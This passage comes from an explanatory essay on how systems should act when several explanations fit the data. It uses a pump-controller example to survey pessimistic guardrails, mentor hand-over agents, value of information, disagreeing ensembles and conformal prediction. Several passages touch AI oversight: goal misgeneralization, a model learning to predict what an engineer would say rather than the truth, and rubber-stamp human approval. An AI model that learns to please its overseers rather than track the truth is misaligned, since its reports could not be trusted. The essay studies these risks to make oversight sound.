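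With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. Explosions were rare, but so were rewards, even when the researchers raised the limit on risk. The simpler method, which uses the highest product, was similarly strict. With α close to 1, the guardrail kept only the leading explanations and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, the guardrail behaved much like one that used the plain average over explanations. Sometimes it led to more explosions and less reward than the average did, and sometimes the reverse.

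This result is disappointing for the method, since the settings with a useful guarantee permitted almost nothing and the usable settings did not clearly beat averaging. More worryingly, a further test found that guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. They overestimated risk often enough overall, but mainly for less dangerous actions.

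Even with a guardrail that used the true explanation, the machine exploded often, because the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. At 10% per pull, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%. Keeping the risk over the whole episode to 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per pull.

### How much caution costs

A guardrail that can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones can't limit harm without also blocking some useful actions. *G-CARB* (2026), which concerns risk limits for AI agents, quantifies this loss. If a type of action causes harm with probability p when nothing blocks it, and the guardrail lets it through with probability q, the expected harm is pq. Keeping that below a limit h requires q to be at most h/p, so the guardrail must block a harmless action that looks the same with a probability of at least 1 − h/p. For example,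 if 20% of pumps that vibrate with the light off would fail, and the owner will accept failures on only 1% of such mornings, the controller has to stop at least 95% of them. A better decision rule can't remove this loss, because the information needed to tell the actions apart is missing.

Pessimism can also rule out safe actions, because a far-fetched explanation may predict that they will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still make such predictions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior.

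Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, develop that idea. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If q is the probability it gives to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most

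(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1. If L is 999, a 0.2% probability of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the takeover.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to trigger a given kind of event that a short program can recognise. So with L that large, if the mentors never cause such a catastrophe, the agent won't either. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description.

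The average number of these safety hand-overs is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with time, so the hand-overs become a vanishing share of a long enough task. But with L at 999, γ at 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, it is about seven million. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. If reaching some result takes abilities that no mentor has, the agent may never reach it. No computer can run the full design, so its practical cost is unknown.

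### When the true explanation is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true explanation is in the set and has some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise, adapted here to pumps. Suppose pumps that vibrate with the light off fail half the time, but the only two explanations in the set put the failure rate at 10% and 90%. Each pump that survives multiplies the odds in favor of the 10% explanation by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. Since survivals and failures are equally common, the weights never settle, and almost all the weight is sometimes on one explanation and sometimes on the other.

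A guardrail with α just below 0.025 would underestimate the risk here. When survivals outnumber failures by two, the 90%-risk explanation has a weight of 1/82, or 1.2%, so the guardrail drops it. It then estimates a 10% risk when the true risk is 50%.

The same thing happens in the earlier hot-oil example, where 20 shifts left the vibration rule with almost no weight. The guardrail would drop that rule and adopt the light rule's estimate of 1%, although 25% of the pumps fail. Wald's rule would do better because it ignores the weights, which are misleading here, and would still stop the pump.

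*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) shows how sensitive a guarantee can be to the assumption that the learner's set of models contains the true one. For a learner with adjustable pessimism, the paper gives an upper bound on how much the learner can overestimate a policy's value on average. One term in the bound is proportional to δ, the probability that the true model is outside the set. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the worst possible mismatch, the bound exceeds the largest possible total reward once δ is above about one in 20,000.

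Calculating the posterior is also difficult. One of Bengio's co-authors, introducing the 2024 paper in the forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, anticipated the objection that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part, and agreed with it. The experiment avoided this difficulty because it had only 1,024 explanations, which a computer can easily check.

### What counts as plausible?

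Someone also has to decide which explanations the controller should guard against. One possible explanation is that the pump follows the light until tonight and fails on every shift after that. Like Goodman's "grue", it fits the whole log. If the controller included this explanation when applying Wald's rule, it would never run the pump again, even with no light and no vibration. Another explanation might be that stopping the pump destroys the plant. With enough strange explanations in the set, every action has a terrible worst case, and the controller has no basis for choosing.

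A worst-case rule therefore needs a cutoff, and setting one means judging how much weight an explanation needs before it counts. With α just below 0.025 and a prior that halves with each bit, the guardrail keeps the vibration rule if the light rule is five bits shorter and drops it at six. Plain averaging changed its answer between three and four bits, so the worst-case method has moved the sensitive point without removing it. A designer could protect the vibration rule at six bits by setting α below about 0.0008, but would first have to decide that an explanation with so little weight should count.

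Still, a designer needs to know less to apply a cutoff than to assign an exact weight. An engineer may not know whether the vibration rule deserves 8% or 40%, but be certain that it deserves more than 2.5%. That is enough for the pump, since engineers know that heavy vibration damages machinery. The method is most convincing in cases like this, where people can name the dangerous explanation and stopping does little harm.

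### When stopping is also dangerous

So far, stopping the pump has only meant missing a payoff of 10. Suppose instead that the pump cools a chemical tank, stopping it spoils a batch and loses 60, and there is no time for an inspection.

| Action | Light rule right | Vibration rule right | Average with equal weights | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | +10 | −100 | −45 | 40 |
| Stop | −60 | −60 | −60 | 70 |

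Under Wald's rule, the system still stops the pump, accepting a sure loss of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 100. Averaging and minimising regret now both favor running it. If the loss from stopping were 150, Wald's rule would favor running it too. Worst-case reasoning can account for the harm of inaction, provided the designer includes that harm in the table. For Singh and Castillo's prisoners, the harm of wrongful detention made the lowest risk estimate the cautious one.

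A guardrail based only on the harm from acting, such as one with a limit of a 5% chance of failure, will block the run no matter how much harm that does to the batch. The guardrail in the 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues is better in this respect because it compares the odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from withholding it. If withholding carries a 30% risk of harm and releasing carries 20%, this guardrail allows the release, whereas a fixed limit of 5% would block it.

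The comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of what happens if the system does nothing, and several explanations may fit the data on that too. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They say that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a safe default. A pump usually has one, but a driverless car in fast traffic may not, since braking hard and carrying on can both cause a collision.

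## When should a system test, ask or decline to act?

Paying 2 for an inspection first is often better for the pump controller than immediately running or stopping the pump. If p is the probability that the vibration rule is right, running is worth 10 − 110p, inspecting is worth 8 − 10p and stopping is worth 0. Running and inspecting are both worth 7.8 when p is 2%, and inspecting is worth 0 when p is 80%. Running is therefore best below 2%, inspecting between 2% and 80%, and stopping above 80%.

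The value of information is the most that the controller should give up for an inspection. With free inspections, the controller would earn 10 when the light rule was right and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10(1 − p). Subtracting what it could earn on average without inspecting gives the value of information, which is 100p when p is below 1/11 and 10(1 − p) when p is higher.

| Probability of failure | Best payoff without inspecting | Value of information | Choice when an inspection costs 2 |
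|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | +8.2 (run) | 1.6 | Run |
| 5% | +4.5 (run) | 5 | Inspect |
| 9.1% | 0 (run or stop) | 9.1 | Inspect |
| 50% | 0 (stop) | 5 | Inspect |
| 90% | 0 (stop) | 1 | Stop |

The trained model's estimate of 1.6% falls just below the lower limit for inspecting, so the controller runs the pump without inspecting first. If the two rules deserve equal weight, inspecting is worth +3 and running is worth −45. The controller uses the model's estimate to calculate the value of inspecting, so when the model is overconfident, inspecting seems less valuable than it is. Minimising the greatest regret avoids this problem because it selects inspection without using any probability.

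An inspection is worth more if the controller can reuse the result. Suppose the pump will vibrate with the light off on 100 mornings, and the same rule holds on all of them. Inspecting once is then better than stopping every time unless p is above 99.8%. The lower limit on p for inspecting stays at 2%, because running the pump on the first morning would also reveal the right rule, at the risk of losing 100.

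A less reliable inspection may be worth nothing. Suppose the rules have equal weight and the inspector identifies the right one 90% of the time. If the inspector reports that the light rule is right, the probability of failure is still 10%, and running the pump has an expected value of −1. The controller would stop the pump whatever the inspector reported, so it gains nothing from the inspection.

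### Choosing a test that separates explanations

A standard way to compare tests is by their expected information gain. This is the entropy of the prediction averaged across the explanations, minus the average entropy of each explanation's own prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome.

Suppose the pump's two rules have equal weight. On a shift with both signals on, both rules give a 95% probability of failure, so the information gain is zero. With vibration alone, the rules give 95% and 1%. Their average, 48%, has an entropy of almost 1 bit, while the separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.18 bits, so the gain is about 0.82 bits. Subtracting the average entropy matters because some outcomes are uncertain under every explanation. If both rules gave a 50% chance of failure, the outcome would be hard to predict, but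 the controller would learn nothing about the rules from observing it.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses this idea to teach a robot what its actions do. For example, wiping a plate cleans it only if the sponge is clean, and knocks over any can standing on the plate. The robot's program keeps many candidate rules, favors simple ones and adds conditions when the simple rules stop fitting. It then plans actions for which the leading candidates predict different results. A surprising observation lowers a rule's weight but doesn't eliminate the rule, because the sensors may be wrong.

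After 100 actions in each of six simulated settings, Jewett and colleagues' program had learned rules that let a planner solve at least 96% of new tasks in five settings and 70% in the sixth. The average was 94%, compared with 58% for the best rival method, which learned mostly from demonstrations by a planner that already knew the true rules. In a fairer test of the choice of actions, with the learning method held fixed, the program learned far more from actions it had chosen than from random ones. A real robot arm solved all 15 of its test tasks after 250 practice actions.

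Mistakes made during practice did little harm in these settings. The score measures information gained but not damage, so in the pump example it would be high for a run with vibration alone, even though that run has an expected value of −45. An inspection costs 2 and gives slightly more information.

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), a simulated player had to discover which of 81 rules determined the correct color in a game with three colored balls. It could look at only one ball at a time. When the player sought information about both the rules and the balls, it found the right rule in 19.4 rounds on average, compared with 28.5 when it sought information only about the balls. When it sought no information, it failed in about half the games.

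Friston and colleagues set the curious player to commit to a rule only when the odds in favor of that rule passed about nine million to one. In one game out of 64, it still settled on a wrong rule after six rounds. Such a mistake would almost never happen if those odds were accurate, so the player's approximate calculation was probably overconfident, which made it stop testing too soon even though it chose good tests.

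### Training models to disagree

These methods start with a list of explanations, but a neural network usually learns only one, and retraining it often produces the same one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network to produce several explanations and then ask for the labels that distinguish them.

One method trains a network with one body and two or more output "heads". Every head learns to fit the labeled examples. The heads also learn to make statistically independent predictions on unlabeled examples from the setting where the network will be used. Just forcing them to disagree could produce two heads that give opposite answers but rely on the same feature. The program then asks a person to label the examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

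For the pump, the unlabeled examples could be sensor readings from mornings with vibration alone, and engineers wouldn't need to know whether the pump would have failed. Training on these readings would push one head towards the light rule and the other towards the vibration rule. A single inspection could then show which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. On the hardest combinations of bird and background, the method reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Using labels to pick the better of the pair raised its accuracy only to 36.0%. With four labels, the method beat two others that used 128. It also did well on Shah's joined pictures of digits and vehicles, where one label was enough to identify the better head. It did worse than an older method on celebrity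 photographs whose training set included some exceptions to the misleading pattern. There it reached 55% on the hardest group, while the older method reached 81% when researchers tuned it for that group.

How well these methods work depends on how often the two features agree in the unlabeled examples. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues compared Lee's method with the one in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains each new model to contradict the earlier ones, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). Lee's method worked best when the features agreed on half of the unlabeled examples, and the other method worked best when they never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. For example, if the light and the vibration gave the same signal on 90% of the unlabeled mornings, the two correct rules would be far from independent,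 so training the heads to be independent would push them away from those rules. If the features always agree, neither method can separate them. Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from training more than two models.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, loosen this requirement. An engineer sets a minimum share of unlabeled examples on which the explanations should differ. Training then makes the heads disagree more confidently on the examples where they already disagree most, and doesn't force disagreement on the rest. With the minimum at 10%, this method beat the others when the features differed on 10% of examples, but its accuracy fell as they differed more often. With the minimum at 50%, it was best when the features differed on at least half the examples and poor when they differed on fewer. Engineers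 therefore still need a rough idea of how often the explanations conflict, though Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate this without labels.

Engineers may also want alternatives to a model they have already trained. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for layer settings that match the original's accuracy but produce different predictions.

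### Declining to answer

If no test is available, a system can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow, an American engineer, worked out the basic rule for when to decline in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining. The expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the probability of being right, so the system should answer only if that probability is above 1 − d. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

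The pump's limits of 2% and 80% follow from the same reasoning, applied to errors with unequal losses. Let p be the probability that running the pump is a mistake. Compared with already knowing the right rule, running it has an expected loss of 100p and stopping it has one of 10(1 − p). Asking an engineer who knows the answer has a loss of 2, so the controller should ask when both expected losses are above 2, which is when p is between 2% and 80%. Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss only if the probabilities are right.

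Engineers often don't trust a model's probabilities enough to calculate from them when it should decline to answer, so they set the limit by experiment. In selective prediction, they choose a minimum confidence for answering and measure the error rate on the held-out cases that meet it. Raising the minimum usually lowers the error rate but leaves more cases for people to decide. The measured rate applies to new cases only if they come from the same source as the held-out ones.

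The logistic model of the pump has 99.9% confidence in its predictions on familiar shifts and 98.4% on a morning with vibration alone. Requiring a minimum confidence of 99% would send that morning to an engineer, while requiring 95% would not, although both minimums give the same results on the log. If a faulty sensor system tripled the readings, the model's confidence would be higher than on any familiar shift, so any minimum low enough to accept familiar cases would also accept the faulty readings.

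Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however poor the model is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual version.

Suppose a controller has learned the light rule from older records, and engineers use the 220 logged shifts to calibrate it. Each shift's score is 1 minus the probability the controller gave to what happened. The 198 uneventful shifts with no signals score 0.01, the 19 failures with both signals score 0.05, and the three exceptions score 0.95 or more. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 210th smallest score, which is 0.05. For a new shift, the prediction set includes every outcome that would score 0.05 or less.

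The proof assumes only that the new shift and the logged ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The new shift's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 221, so the chance that it is among the lowest 210 is 210/221, or just over 95%.

On the morning with vibration alone, holding scores 0.01 and failing scores 0.99, so the set contains only "holds" and the controller doesn't ask. The guarantee doesn't cover this morning, because the log contains no shifts like it. Even if one shift in 50 had vibration alone, the sets could be wrong on all of those shifts and still reach 95% coverage overall. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about the data. Some versions guarantee it within groups that engineers define in advance, but these need more data. Others adjust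 the cut-off after misses, which for the pump would mean after failures.

Hullman and colleagues also question whether coverage is what a decision-maker needs. A set doesn't show how credible each of its members is. For example, "holds or fails" could describe a pump with a 10% chance of failure, which the controller should inspect, or one with a 90% chance, which it should stop. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that such sets are ideal for someone who follows Wald's rule and seeks the best worst-case result, but that rule has its drawbacks. People also misread the 95% as applying to the case in front of them. Still, a set with several members can prompt a doctor to gather more evidence, which a single confident answer would not.

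### The theory of asking for help

Reinforcement learners normally find out what works by trying everything, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are permanent. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another leads to low rewards forever, a learner with no other information can't guarantee a good result. Several theorists therefore give the learner a mentor who can choose an action on request.

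The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is a forerunner of the "golden handcuffs" agent. It ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and selects from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case value among those models. At each step it also estimates how well the mentor would do, and hands control to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin.

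Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. For a given kind of event, a designer can also set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will never cause its first occurrence. These results require the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities the agent considers. They don't include a figure for how many questions the agent will ask, and the calculation is intractable in general. The choice of β matters even in the pump example. With β at 95%, the agent would ignore the vibration rule once the light rule had more than 95% of the weight, although an inspection is worth its price until the light rule has 98%.

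In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace posteriors with the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. They measure success by the probability of getting through every step without a catastrophe. Their first result is that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

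Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and the right action in one kind reveals nothing about the others. If the agent can ask only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds. If half its guesses are wrong, it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Even if each wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe entirely is about 1 in 77,000.

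The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, but asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Its mistakes are then rare and small. As the run gets longer, the total risk it adds to the mentor's own approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

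*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. It also improves the limit on questions about avoiding catastrophe. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
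|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |

These figures leave out constant factors and describe a worst case, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. But the limit on added risk shrinks at about the same rate as the share of questions. When each input has ten numbers, making this limit ten times smaller takes roughly 10^22 times as many steps. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the theory would be useful for images only if a few features captured what matters.

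Asking when a situation is unfamiliar is more practical than using the formula. With the engineers' codes of ±1 for vibration and ±2 for the light, a morning with vibration alone is a distance of 2 from the nearest logged shift. An agent whose limit is below 2 would ask, however confident its model was. But the distance depends on the codes, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar situations is far from trivial. If hot oil is the danger and nobody logs the temperature, a fatal morning can be at zero distance from hundreds of safe ones.

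### When asking or testing fails

Sometimes no safe test can separate the explanations. If the inspection were unavailable, running the vibrating pump might be the only way to learn which explanation is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents that may have learned the wrong goal, using situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. It notes that the method needs other assumptions if no such situation is available before deployment. Engineers could destroy a cheap pump in a workshop instead of the real one, but they would be assuming that the two fail for the same reasons.

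Asking the same person for more answers may not show which explanation is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, since both explanations fit all the labels. Only a case that the engineer gets wrong could separate them, and someone else would have to notice the mistake.

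A test must also finish in time to be useful. In the earlier example of the pump that cools a chemical tank, suppose the two rules have equal weight. An inspection that finishes before the batch spoils is worth −27, which is better than −45 for running the pump and −60 for stopping it. An inspection that finishes too late is worth about −62, so the controller should run the pump without inspecting first. Uber's car had even less time, since it identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

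The guarantees for asking depend on the mentor's judgement. An agent that matches a mentor who would run the vibrating pump meets Plaut and colleagues' standard, even if the pump fails. Asking what the mentor would do is also safer than asking for approval because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never take. An engineer who would never think of disconnecting the warning light might still approve a long plan that includes that step.

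An engineer who approves every request gives the system no information, because the answer is the same whichever explanation of the data is correct. Frequent requests probably encourage this habit. If 999 requests in 1,000 turn out to be harmless, the engineer has little reason to study the next one closely. A system that sends fewer requests may get better answers, but to do so it needs a way to identify the doubtful cases.

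A system that doesn't detect that its data are ambiguous won't ask. The controller with the 1.6% estimate would follow Chow's rule correctly and still run the pump. Engineers can avoid relying on that estimate by requiring an inspection whenever the combination of signals isn't in the log. This would catch vibration without the light, but not hot oil in a pump with no temperature sensor.
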